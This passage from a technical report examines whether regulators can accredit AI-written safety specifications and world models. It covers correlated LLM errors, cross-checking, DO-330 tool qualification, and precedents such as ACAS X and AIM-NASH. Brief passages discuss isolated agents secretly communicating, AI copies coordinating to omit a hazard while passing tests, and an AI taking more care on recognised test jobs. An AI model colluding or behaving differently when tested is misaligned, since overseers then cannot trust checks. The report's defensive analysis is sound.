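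Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment also showed a benefit from combining programs. According to Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

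Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of these made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

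Coding tools from different suppliers often made the same mistakes. In 87 of 158 pairs of imperfect programs from different tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs that needed the smallest circle enclosing three points instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A smaller group of failures arose because the specification did not define how to measure an angle. Two interpretations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers once the program rounded its numbers. Knight and Leveson had considered the specification free of such problems, but the AI-written programs exposed this one.

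Majority voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs per million, almost as many as a single program near the bottom of the ranking (429 at the 95th percentile), because voting doesn't correct mistakes that most of the group share.

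### How alike language models' mistakes are

Larger studies of language models mostly use multiple-choice questions, where researchers can see whether two models choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

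Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would give the same answer about 81% of the time. Agreement beyond chance is measured by κ, which is zero when models agree no more than chance would predict and one when they agree completely. If the two models agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, κ rose with ability, although the comparison included only pairs from different developers.

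Nogueira's team tested programs written by 12 language models on 224 problems and found, by contrast, that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two models with the least similar failures were both fairly capable, while the two with the most similar failures were both weak. Programs by different models still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, especially on extreme inputs.

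The studies may disagree because they measure different things. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and those that still attract one strong model may attract them all. Some of the agreement could also come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as making the same mistake. A program can go wrong in many more ways. So can a specification, but the hard part of writing one is often interpreting a sentence, which is closer to multiple choice because there are only a few plausible readings. All three studies also include many models that are now old. An authority therefore has no good reason to assume that cross-checks will become either stronger or weaker as language models improve.

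The results on voting are more consistent. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one language model. Voting may help even less with interpreting written rules. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

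Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 gave the right answer, though it was often outvoted. This is a strong argument for having people settle differences, as in the procedure above, instead of letting the majority win. If 90% of language models would misread a clause, a majority of three misreads it 97% of the time, but there is a 27% chance that at least one reads it correctly and exposes the problem.

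### Where shared mistakes come from

Language models from competing companies learn from much of the same text. If most published battery models treat the battery as a single unit, several AI systems may all leave out differences between its cells. Changing the design of the network is unlikely to solve this. In a preliminary analysis of models with an unusual design, Goel's team concluded that a different design may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse.

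Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can copy mistakes, and the buyer may not know it has happened. Kim's team found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the team knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An authority that chose this pair because the models came from different companies would have gained almost nothing from cross-checking them, even though the overlap does not prove that one learned from the other.

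Common benchmarks have a less direct effect. Developers who compete on the same tests will find and repair the same weaknesses, and those that remain are likely to be ones the tests do not cover. If no popular benchmark includes ageing batteries, developers have little reason to notice that their models handle them badly.

Even authors who have nothing else in common can make the same error because they work from the same source text, as with the access rule about private receivers. Cross-checking reveals an ambiguity in that text only if the authors resolve it differently. If every language model takes "the battery's temperature" to mean the average, the solver will prove their specifications equivalent.

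Giving every author the same list of definitions can introduce a shared mistake. The list ensures that the specifications refer to the same quantities, which a solver needs in order to compare them. But if it defines T as the average temperature, no author is likely to limit the temperature of the hottest cell. It is safer to give the authors only the raw readings from each sensor and have them define everything else. This makes the solver's task harder, but the comparison then covers the definitions as well as the rules.

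### What agreement and disagreement justify

A proof of equivalence justifies the conclusion that two specifications accept exactly the same recordings. How far it also supports their correctness depends on how often the authors make the same mistake. Suppose each of two language models misreads 20% of the difficult clauses in a requirement. The table gives three invented cases:

| If one misreads a clause, how often the other does too | If both misread it, how often they do so in the same way | Clauses on which they agree | Share of agreed clauses that are wrong |
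|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 10% | 64% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 76% | 8% |
| 90% | 87% | 94% | 17% |

Agreement cuts the risk of error from 20% to less than 1% in the first case but barely reduces it in the last. The language models agree most often in the last case, so an authority that sees 94% agreement cannot tell from that figure alone whether both models are highly accurate or both are making the same mistakes.

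Disagreement is more informative than agreement because its value as evidence does not require independent authors. If a recording satisfies one specification and violates the other, at least one author misread the requirement or the requirement allows both readings, so either a specification or the requirement needs repair. This holds even if the two authors are copies of the same language model or one of them did careless work.

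Two different specifications may both be acceptable when a requirement leaves room for choice. For example, "Keep a safe margin below 55 °C" permits a limit of 50 °C or 52 °C. The authority could adopt the lower limit or ask the engineers for an exact number.

Some safety systems already stop when their programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention the system that controls the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, which ran two programs and disconnected itself if their results differed by more than a set amount for too long. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This approach suits accreditation well because an authority can usually wait a week while engineers investigate, whereas a controller in flight may need an answer within milliseconds, which is a reason to have programs vote instead.

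Keeping authors apart can limit communication, which is an important defence against mistaken requirements. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because the necessary restrictions would have hindered communication between software and system engineers. An AI author that cannot ask what "above 50 °C for ten minutes" means has to guess. An authority could copy Knight and Leveson, who answered questions in writing and sent the answer to every programmer if a question revealed a general flaw. A wrong answer would then mislead every author, so somebody should check the answers as carefully as the requirement.

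### Evidence of independence

Civil aviation guidelines let a manufacturer claim credit for diverse software only if it demonstrates the benefit, as Littlewood and colleagues explain. An authority could require the same of anyone who offers agreement between AI systems as evidence.

The most direct evidence comes from problems with known answers. The authority gives both language models T clauses to formalise and counts the mistakes, F_A and F_B. If the mistakes were independent and every clause equally hard, the expected number of clauses that both get wrong would be:

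expected shared mistakes = F_A × F_B / T

If two language models each make 100 mistakes across 1,000 clauses, and their mistakes are independent, they should share about ten. The actual number would usually fall between about five and 16. If they share 60, they are clearly not independent, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Some of the excess shared mistakes may come from clauses that are hard for everyone. The authority can check this by grouping the clauses by difficulty, based on other authors' results, and repeating the calculation within each group. If the excess disappears, varying difficulty explains it, as in Eckhardt and Lee's result. If it remains, a common ancestor or hidden contact becomes more likely. The shared mistakes are real in both cases, but in the second case pairing the model with a different one might remove them.

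The method works poorly when mistakes are rare. If each language model gets only ten of the 1,000 clauses wrong and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of shared mistakes is 0.1. The authority would therefore expect to see none, but by the 3/N rule, seeing none shows only that the rate of shared mistakes is below about 0.3%. The rate under independence is 0.01%, and confirming that takes about 30,000 clauses. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

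Measuring how often two specifications fail together is simpler than relying on their independence. Independence would let an authority multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny one, but if the authority has to test the pair until it confirms the tiny rate, the multiplication saves no work. If engineers try 3,000 dangerous recordings and find none that both specifications accept, then both accept at most about 0.1% of such recordings, however similar the language models that wrote them. Results on shared mistakes are still useful for choosing which language models to pair.

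Records of a language model's origins can also help with that choice. An authority could ask each developer which earlier models it started from, whose outputs it trained on and which data it bought. Developers may refuse to answer or may not know, so their answers can be a reason to test a pair of models but should not replace the test.

The authority also needs evidence that the authors worked separately. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another. The authority should therefore run each author on a separate system without a shared network or file store, and keep the logs. It could also plant a harmless invented term in one author's instructions and search for it in the other's work. Finding the term would prove a leak, but the authors could have communicated even if it doesn't appear.

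Isolating two copies of an AI system cannot stop them from coordinating if each can predict what the other will do. Both could deliberately leave the same hazard out of a world model without exchanging messages. They could also behave well on every test problem, so counting their shared mistakes would not expose them. Using models from unrelated developers makes this harder, and so does having people write one of the versions. Having people write a full version would defeat the purpose of using AI, but engineers could formalise the dozen most important clauses before seeing any AI's work, and a solver could compare their clauses with the AI's as part of the same procedure.

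## Whether software tool qualification can apply

Proofs, tests, expert reviews and cross-checks provide evidence about one artefact at a time. Tool qualification might let an authority rely on the AI system itself that produces the artefacts, as engineers rely on qualified code generators and test tools.

### When a tool needs qualification

Aircraft software follows DO-178C, and its companion document DO-330 explains how to qualify a tool. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and its output is not verified, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the standards' publishers. If people or other tools fully verify the output, the tool needs no qualification, however it works inside. A manufacturer could therefore use a language model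 to write flight software if it verified that software as thoroughly as DO-178C requires for any other.

When a tool's output isn't verified, the required level of qualification depends on what an undetected tool error could do. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) points out that many tool errors are harmless. If a code generator crashes or writes code that won't compile, no faulty software reaches the aircraft. An error is dangerous when it makes the software violate its requirements and no later step catches it.

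DO-178C distinguishes tools that could insert an error from tools that could only miss one. It is stricter about a checking tool if engineers use its result to justify skipping other work, such as when a proof about the code lets them drop some tests. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* lists the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

| What the tool could do | Level A software (failure could be catastrophic) | Level B | Level C | Level D |
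|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, while a TQL-5 tool must meet only 14. At TQL-5 the applicant does not have to show how the tool was developed, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls "a full black box approach". The Forum says a tool can insert errors through the requirements, architecture or code it produces. An AI that wrote unverified specifications for level A software would therefore need TQL-1.

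The standards for cars and industrial equipment follow similar reasoning. ISO 26262, the automotive standard, combines two ratings: whether a faulty tool could introduce or miss a safety-related error, and how likely somebody is to prevent or detect that error. A code generator whose output is thoroughly tested can get the lowest confidence level, which requires no qualification, while the same generator without those tests gets the highest. IEC 61508, which covers many industries, has three classes of tool. T1 tools cannot affect the running program, T2 tools can miss faults in it, and T3 tools produce output that can become part of it. The standard requires the most evidence for T3 tools.

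### The argument against qualifying a generative model

A sceptic could argue as follows that no generative model can qualify:

1. Qualification measures a tool against operational requirements, which state what its users need it to do.
2. The tool must behave repeatably, or tests would not show what it will do next time.
3. Qualification covers one version of the tool in one environment.
4. The tests must represent the tool's actual use.
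5. A generative model has no complete operational requirements, gives different answers to the same question, changes often and faces tasks that nobody can sample properly.

Repeatability is the easiest of these to achieve. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains that even at TQL-5, an applicant must describe the "means to ensure the determinism of the tool". Language models usually choose each word at random from a list of probable ones, so two runs can produce different battery models. Developers can prevent this by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most probable word.

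Rounding can still cause differences. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order, and a shared server may change the order according to how many other requests it is handling. Such a difference occasionally changes which of two almost equally probable words is chosen, and the answers diverge from there. A dedicated machine that always does the arithmetic in the same order avoids the problem, although it may be slower.

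However, repeatability is less useful for a language model than for a compiler. A compiler applies the same rule to every addition, so one correct translation is good evidence about the next. A deterministic language model may still treat "keep the battery below 55 °C" and "hold the battery under 55 °C" differently, in which case testing one wording would provide little evidence about the other.

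The authority can also fix the version by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and refusing output from any other file. This is simple for a model that anyone can download. But the supplier of a commercial service controls the file and can replace or withdraw it, so the authority would need a binding agreement with the supplier. If an AI agent searches the web or keeps notes from earlier jobs, the developer would also have to freeze the web content and notes it uses.

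A frozen model will soon be worse than the newest ones. But DO-178C allows credit for a tool only within a specific airborne system, so a manufacturer already has to justify a tool again for each new project. The manufacturer could keep the old model for one aircraft and seek qualification for a newer one for the next.

Operational requirements are a much greater difficulty. Under DO-330, the tool's users write them down, review whether they are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, and then run the tool to see whether it meets their needs (Pothon 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*). Engineers can do this for a generator that turns diagrams into code, because the diagrams use a limited set of blocks and the requirements can state what code each block should produce.

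Nobody can do the same for the task "write a model of this battery that is good enough for a safety proof". The requirements would have to state which causes of overheating the model must include, and engineers who could list those for every battery would already have done much of the modelling. Without such a list, it may be impossible to tell whether the tool has failed. For example, if the AI leaves out dust on the fans, one engineer may call this an error and another a reasonable simplification.

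Narrower tasks can have complete requirements. If the AI only reads a fan manufacturer's test report and enters the cooling rate in a fixed equation, one sentence can state the requirement, and each report has one right answer. Translating rules from a restricted form of English with a precise grammar into temporal logic is another example. But the more precisely engineers can define a task, the more likely an ordinary program can do it, and an ordinary program is easier to qualify. Qualifying a language model makes most sense when the input is untidy but the right answer is clear, as with test reports in a hundred different layouts.

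Tests can represent a tool's use only if somebody has defined that use, so open-ended tasks fail here too. Even for a narrow task, the usual method does not carry over well to a language model, because engineers don't know which inputs the model treats alike. By contrast, they can test a generator with 50 kinds of block by trying each kind and all 1,225 pairs, because the generator applies the same rule wherever a block occurs.

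They could instead test it on a random sample of real jobs. By the 3/N rule, 300 jobs without an error would show with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 1% of them. That rate could be acceptable even in aviation, because DO-178C, in a passage that LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes, calls for confidence "at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool takes over. If engineers who copy cooling rates by hand make mistakes in 2% of cases, even after review, a tool with a 1% error rate could be an improvement.

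This is a good answer for routine work by an AI that has no reason to behave differently during tests. It is less convincing if the AI makes fewer but worse mistakes than people do, or if it can recognise test jobs and take more care over them. An authority could reduce the risk of the AI recognising test jobs by mixing them with real ones.

The sceptic's argument therefore does not hold for generative models in general, because their weights can be frozen, their sampling can be made repeatable, and some tasks have complete requirements. It does hold when they are used to write world models and top-level specifications, which are the tasks that guaranteed-safe AI most needs.

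An AI reviewer is easier to qualify than an AI author. A tool that only looks for faults cannot insert any, and TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box, which suits a neural network whose workings nobody can read. If engineers still carry out every other check, the reviewer needs no qualification, since nobody claims credit for it. If a clean report from the AI replaces the human review it automates, the reviewer needs TQL-5. If the report also justifies dropping tests of level A software, the reviewer needs TQL-4, and Pothon notes that the applicant must then document all of the tool's functions and describe its architecture in more detail. Whenever credit is claimed, operational requirements remain a problem, because "report any hazard that the author forgot" is not a complete requirement in the way that "report any two clauses that contradict each other" is.

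### NASA's trial qualifications

Formal methods tools, which analyze software mathematically, are a useful comparison because engineers rely on their results. These tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA commissioned two studies that ran from 2014 to 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the one led by Kestrel Technology, with researchers from Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies.

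The Kestrel team simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, which uses abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges of values, such as "between 40 and 55 °C", to cover many possible runs at once. The team published the resulting documents as examples for authorities and applicants. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also covers theoretical problems of soundness that might affect the qualification of three categories of tool.

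A method is sound if it never declares a false statement true. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires applicants to provide evidence of soundness, because an unsound method can pass faulty software. Members of both NASA teams discussed this at a 2015 seminar. Its summary, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), stresses that soundness depends on how people use a method. The same method can be sound for one kind of problem and unsound for another.

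The battery shows how this can happen. In the earlier temperature equation, suppose the disturbance can reach 1.5 degrees a minute and the battery starts at its target. A model checker that searches the first ten minutes will correctly report that the temperature never gets more than 9.8 degrees above the target, which is within the 12-degree limit. An engineer who takes this as proof that the battery is always safe will be wrong, because the temperature can pass the limit in the sixteenth minute. A qualification that named the tool but not the claims its results may support would miss this error, because the tool itself worked correctly.

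Evidence of soundness comes from an argument about the tool's algorithm. For a model checker, experts can show which settings make the search cover every state. No comparable argument exists for a language model that reads a specification and judges whether it is safe. Tests might show that the language model is rarely wrong, but soundness requires that it never judge an unsafe specification to be safe. Its judgment is therefore unlikely to count as formal evidence under DO-333.

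The seminar's participants also concluded that qualifying a tool can be much simpler than academics might expect, and that unnecessary expense could do more harm than good by discouraging the use of tools that find errors. A regulator that set impossible conditions for AI checkers might likewise end up with fewer checks. But the Kestrel exercise was a simulation, so no authority had to risk an aircraft on the result, and both of its tools were conventional programs. It supports the view that tools for formal reasoning can be qualified under DO-330, but provides no direct evidence about generative models.

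Kestrel's team also examined how to reduce risk when several tools work in a chain. This is relevant to guaranteed-safe AI, where one program might translate the AI's world model into logic, another search for a proof and a third check the proof. The chain could fail even if each program works as intended, for instance if the model gives the cooling in kilowatts and the translator reads it as watts.

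In the other study, led by Wagner and Cofer at Rockwell Collins, researchers simulated qualifying Kind 2, a model checker that can produce proof certificates. They also investigated whether developers could qualify the small program that checks the certificates "in lieu of qualifying the model checker itself".

### Qualifying the checker instead of the author

The idea is older than the NASA studies. In *Formal Safety Certification of Auto-Generated Aerospace Software*, Denney and Fischer proposed generating a safety proof for each program a code generator writes, so that trust would no longer depend on qualifying the generator. DO-330 also discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one.

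Nobody needs to qualify an AI that finds proofs if a qualified proof checker checks them. The checker accepts or rejects a certificate by fixed rules, so its operational requirements are complete. It can miss an error but cannot insert one, so it needs only TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the proof justifies dropping other checks on level A or B software. However, somebody has to generate and check a separate certificate for every claim.

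An AI system might also write the checker. A further paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that tools used to build a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool need qualification if nobody verifies their output. An AI that wrote a checker at one of these levels would therefore need qualification, unless people or other tools verified the checker. A machine-checked proof of the checker could supply much of that verification.

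The approach already has limits for ordinary code generators. Pothon reports success where engineers can define the whole output precisely, as with a configuration file or a database. Source code generated from design models needs a mix of qualified tools, manual reviews and analysis, because no single tool is likely to cover every verification objective. For example, comparing the code with the design may not reveal that it runs too slowly or uses too much memory. Verifying the output also earns less credit than qualifying the generator, since the developer cannot use an unqualified generator to justify less testing.

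A checker needs something to compare the output with. For a proof, this is the stated theorem and the rules of logic. The comparison gets weaker for other things that an AI might write:

| What the AI writes | What a qualified tool can compare it with | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | The stated theorem and the rules of logic | Whether the theorem is the right one |
| A detailed specification | A shorter specification that people wrote | Whether the shorter one is right |
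| A top-level specification | Known cases and a few agreed properties | Whether it expresses what people want |
| A world model | Measurements and established equations | Whether it holds where nobody has measured |

In the second row, a proof shows that an AI's detailed requirements together keep every cell below 55 °C. This arrangement also shortens human review. The AI needs no qualification for that property, because a qualified checker can confirm the proof. But the 55 °C limit is at the top of the chain, so there is no higher specification from which a tool could derive it.

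Deciding whether a top-level specification or a world model is right is validation, so a better checker would not remove this difficulty. Pothon notes that validating software requirements lies outside DO-178C and is left to the engineers responsible for the whole system. Tool qualification gives credit for DO-178C processes that a tool takes over, and this validation is not one of them. DO-330 does require validation of a tool's own operational requirements, but that concerns whether the tool suits its users. A tool could meet all 76 objectives and still write a battery model that omits fan failure, if nobody had required it to include that failure.

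Developers could qualify a program to compare a world model's predicted temperatures with measured ones, but that comparison is only part of validating the model. People still have to decide which conditions to measure and how large an error is acceptable. If they never take measurements with a fan switched off, the program can correctly report a perfect match even though the model's predictions for that condition are wrong.

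Developers might also propose a second AI author as the checker. Pothon analyses a similar arrangement, in which one code generator writes the official code, a second writes its own version, and a comparison program looks for differences. On this analysis, the first generator needs no qualification. The second generator and the comparison program together need only TQL-5, the lowest level, if the developer claims credit only for verifying the first generator's code. The same reasoning might seem to justify accepting two language models and a solver at that level.

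The first obstacle is that the analysis is Pothon's own view, since the aviation user group that discussed the subject could not agree. The second is that the analysis requires protection against common causes of error. Pothon argues that two tools cannot count as dissimilar if they use the same code libraries, and that even a shared programming language may be a problem. Language models trained on much of the same text have a more serious common cause of error, and replacing a library would not remove it.

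### Official guidance in late 2026

New aviation guidance on AI mostly concerns AI inside aircraft and other aviation systems. In response to the EU AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with the stated purpose of ensuring its safe use in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules of particular aviation fields. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026, while developers were in Cologne demonstrating AI systems for cockpits, safety work and certification.

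EASA's scale of AI levels also fits AI systems in operation better than AI systems that write specifications. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA defines the levels by the relationship between an AI system and its human end user. They run from automated information-gathering at level 0 to operation with little or no human intervention at level 3. An AI that helps an engineer write a world model might be rated level 1, as assistance. That rating would be a poor measure of the danger, because an omission from the model could stay in a safety proof for years after the engineer approved it.

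The standards bodies have drawn a similar boundary. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) described their joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, as guidelines for aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with machine learning". EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gave the draft a different title that refers to products "implementing AI". Neither title suggests that the document covers ordinary software that an AI helped to write. SAE and EUROCAE aimed to publish the document in June 2026. EUROCAE has also planned companion reports, and aims to publish those on supporting information and reinforcement learning in June 2027.

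The older rules therefore still apply to tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C, including its conditions for tool qualification, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches the FAA document as far as practicable. These rules apply to any software tool, so they cover language models, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. The FAA describes its method as an acceptable means of compliance and "not the only means", so an applicant could propose another way to justify an AI tool but would have to persuade the authority without an established precedent.

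The situation for cars is much the same. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety-related systems in road vehicles that use AI. Its discussion of confidence in software tools concerns the tools that engineers use to build AI models. For a language model that writes a specification for conventional braking software, the natural rules to consult are the general tool rules of ISO 26262.

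Regulators outside aviation can use DO-330, because its publishers wrote it for use in other fields too. Pothon explains that a field must declare that DO-330 applies, define its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and decide which level follows from them. An energy regulator adopting it for grid batteries should not just copy the aviation criteria, because they don't clearly cover an AI that writes world models. A world model is not part of the controller's software, so the AI that writes it arguably cannot insert an error into that software. On a literal reading, the AI might count as a tool that can only cause errors to be missed, which would put it at TQL-5 with 14 objectives. But leaving fan failure out of the model could cause a fire, just as a bug in the controller could. The regulator's criteria should therefore treat the premises of a safety proof as a separate kind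 of output that always needs validation, regardless of how the tool that wrote them is qualified.

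## Machine-built models that authorities have accepted

Authorities have accepted several models that no person wrote line by line, including a table of advice for pilots, a neural network that scores liver biopsies and a learned weather model. These are indirect precedents for accrediting a world model, because none of them is the premise of a safety proof. But each authority had to decide what use to allow, what evidence to accept and what to do when the model changes.

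### Collision advice for pilots

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system developed by the FAA. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), it gives pilots vertical advice, such as to climb or descend, to keep them from hitting other aircraft. Engineers did not write the advice for each situation. They wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move during an encounter and put a cost on each bad outcome, and a computer then found the advice with the lowest expected cost:

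V(s) = min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)]

Here s is the situation, including the aircraft's heights, their climb rates and the time left before they meet. The advice is a, the possible next situations are s′, and V is the expected cost from a given situation onward. The computer works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet and stores the results in a table.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and one point for an alert. In one situation, the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100,000 if it issues an alert. The average penalty is 10 points for silence and 1.1 for an alert, so the table contains an alert. In a milder situation, where silence leaves a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision, its average penalty is only 0.5 points, so silence is the better choice. If the penalty for an alert were 20 points, the system would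 stay silent in both situations.

In ACAS X, the probabilities are the world model and the costs act as a specification. People chose both, and the machine produced only the decisions. ACAS X is therefore a good precedent for accepting a machine's output when reviewers can examine the premises behind it, but a weaker one for accepting a world model or specification that a machine wrote.

The developers tested the tables largely by simulating encounters and counting near misses and unnecessary alerts. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real ones. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) cites a statistical model of encounters in US airspace between cooperative aircraft, which carry transponders. Success in those encounters would be weak evidence that the tables work when an aircraft meets a glider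 without a transponder.

Jeannin and colleagues used proof to find conditions under which the advice is safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes their result as an envelope that allows any advice that provably avoids a collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* describes two versions of the safety condition. The first states directly that the aircraft stay far enough apart over time, which is easy to understand but too slow to check on board. The second is an explicit formula that is quicker to evaluate. A proof connects the two, so reviewers can read the first while the aircraft uses the second.

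The theorem still rests on assumptions, such as how quickly the pilot reacts. Suppose another aircraft is ten seconds away at the same height, and the pilot must climb 100 feet to avoid it. At 1,500 feet per minute, ignoring the time needed to reach that rate, the climb takes four seconds. A pilot who reacts in five seconds finishes the climb with a second to spare, but one who reacts in eight seconds finishes two seconds too late.

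Jeannin's team compared the theorem with a version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where the system's advice conflicted with it. Each conflict gives developers a specific case to investigate, though it doesn't always mean a collision, because later advice may still separate the aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers* examined neural networks that researchers had proposed for the same job. In encounters with an aircraft in level flight, it found a network that first advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent of at least 1,500. This finding shows that a proof can expose bad advice in a model that people can't read, although those networks were not the tables that authorities accepted.

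Outsiders can do such checks only with access to the system. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System* (2015) mentions a separate probabilistic analysis of ACAS X, but notes that the system was not publicly available. Most other researchers could not have repeated the work.

In 2018 the standards body RTCA published DO-385, the standard for the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. A computer can produce a new table as soon as someone changes a penalty or a probability, but manufacturers build to the published standard and cannot simply install the new table. The system also has a limited role. It advises the pilot only when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and the pilot carries out the manoeuvre. But the pilot is a weak check on the advice, with only seconds to question it.

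### A tool for reading liver biopsies

MASH is a severe form of fatty liver disease. In drug trials, pathologists score biopsies to decide which patients can enter and whether a treatment has worked, but they often disagree. The company PathAI trained a tool called AIM-NASH to score fat, inflammation, scarring and ballooning, a kind of swelling in liver cells.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its opinion in February 2025 and describes it as the agency's first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. In the United States, FDA (2025) qualified its first AI drug development tool in December. "Qualification" here means accepting the tool for a stated use in drug trials and is unrelated to DO-330.

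The accepted use is narrow. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows AIM-NASH to help one central pathologist in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, using slides from a single scanner model. The pathologist first checks that the sample is usable and looks for other disease, then accepts or rejects each AIM-NASH score.

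PathAI used 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists to train the networks that recognise tissue. Ten pathologists supplied the scores for training a second set of networks, which learned each pathologist's bias and removed it from the final result. PathAI then tested the tool on two sets of trial data that it had not used in training, and locked the model before the main validation began.

The largest study covered 1,501 cases from three drug trials. Two panels, each with two experts and a third to break ties, set the reference scores. Eight other pathologists read the slides unaided, with at least three reads per case, and six more worked with AIM-NASH. The table gives agreement with the panels as weighted kappa. This form of the κ used earlier for language models penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

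| Feature | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | Pathologist alone | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

To pass the test, the tool had to be no more than 0.1 worse than unaided pathologists, and it passed on all four features. It helped most with inflammation and ballooning, on which pathologists disagree most, and made almost no difference to the other two. EMA also questioned whether single pathologists were the right comparison, since one pathologist with AIM-NASH is meant to replace a panel of three. PathAI then compared the assisted readings with those of a second panel. The assisted readings agreed slightly less well with the reference, but the difference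 was within the 0.1 margin.

AIM-NASH is also more consistent than pathologists. When technicians scanned the same slides on three different days, it gave the same score 93–96% of the time, depending on the feature. With different scanners and operators at three sites, its scores agreed 85–91% of the time, while pairs of pathologists agreed on 45–70% of scores. Five runs on the same images gave identical results, so the variation came from the scanning. An authority that only reran the software on the same images would not have found this variation.

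The evidence had gaps. Fewer than 1% of the cases in the main study had no scarring, and fewer than 1% had no inflammation. All the validation data came from the United States. One study tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool found each feature, and missed its target of a success rate reliably above 85%. The rate for ballooning was 87%, but the confidence interval extended down to 83%. EMA accepted the tool anyway, partly because a pathologist also reads each slide.

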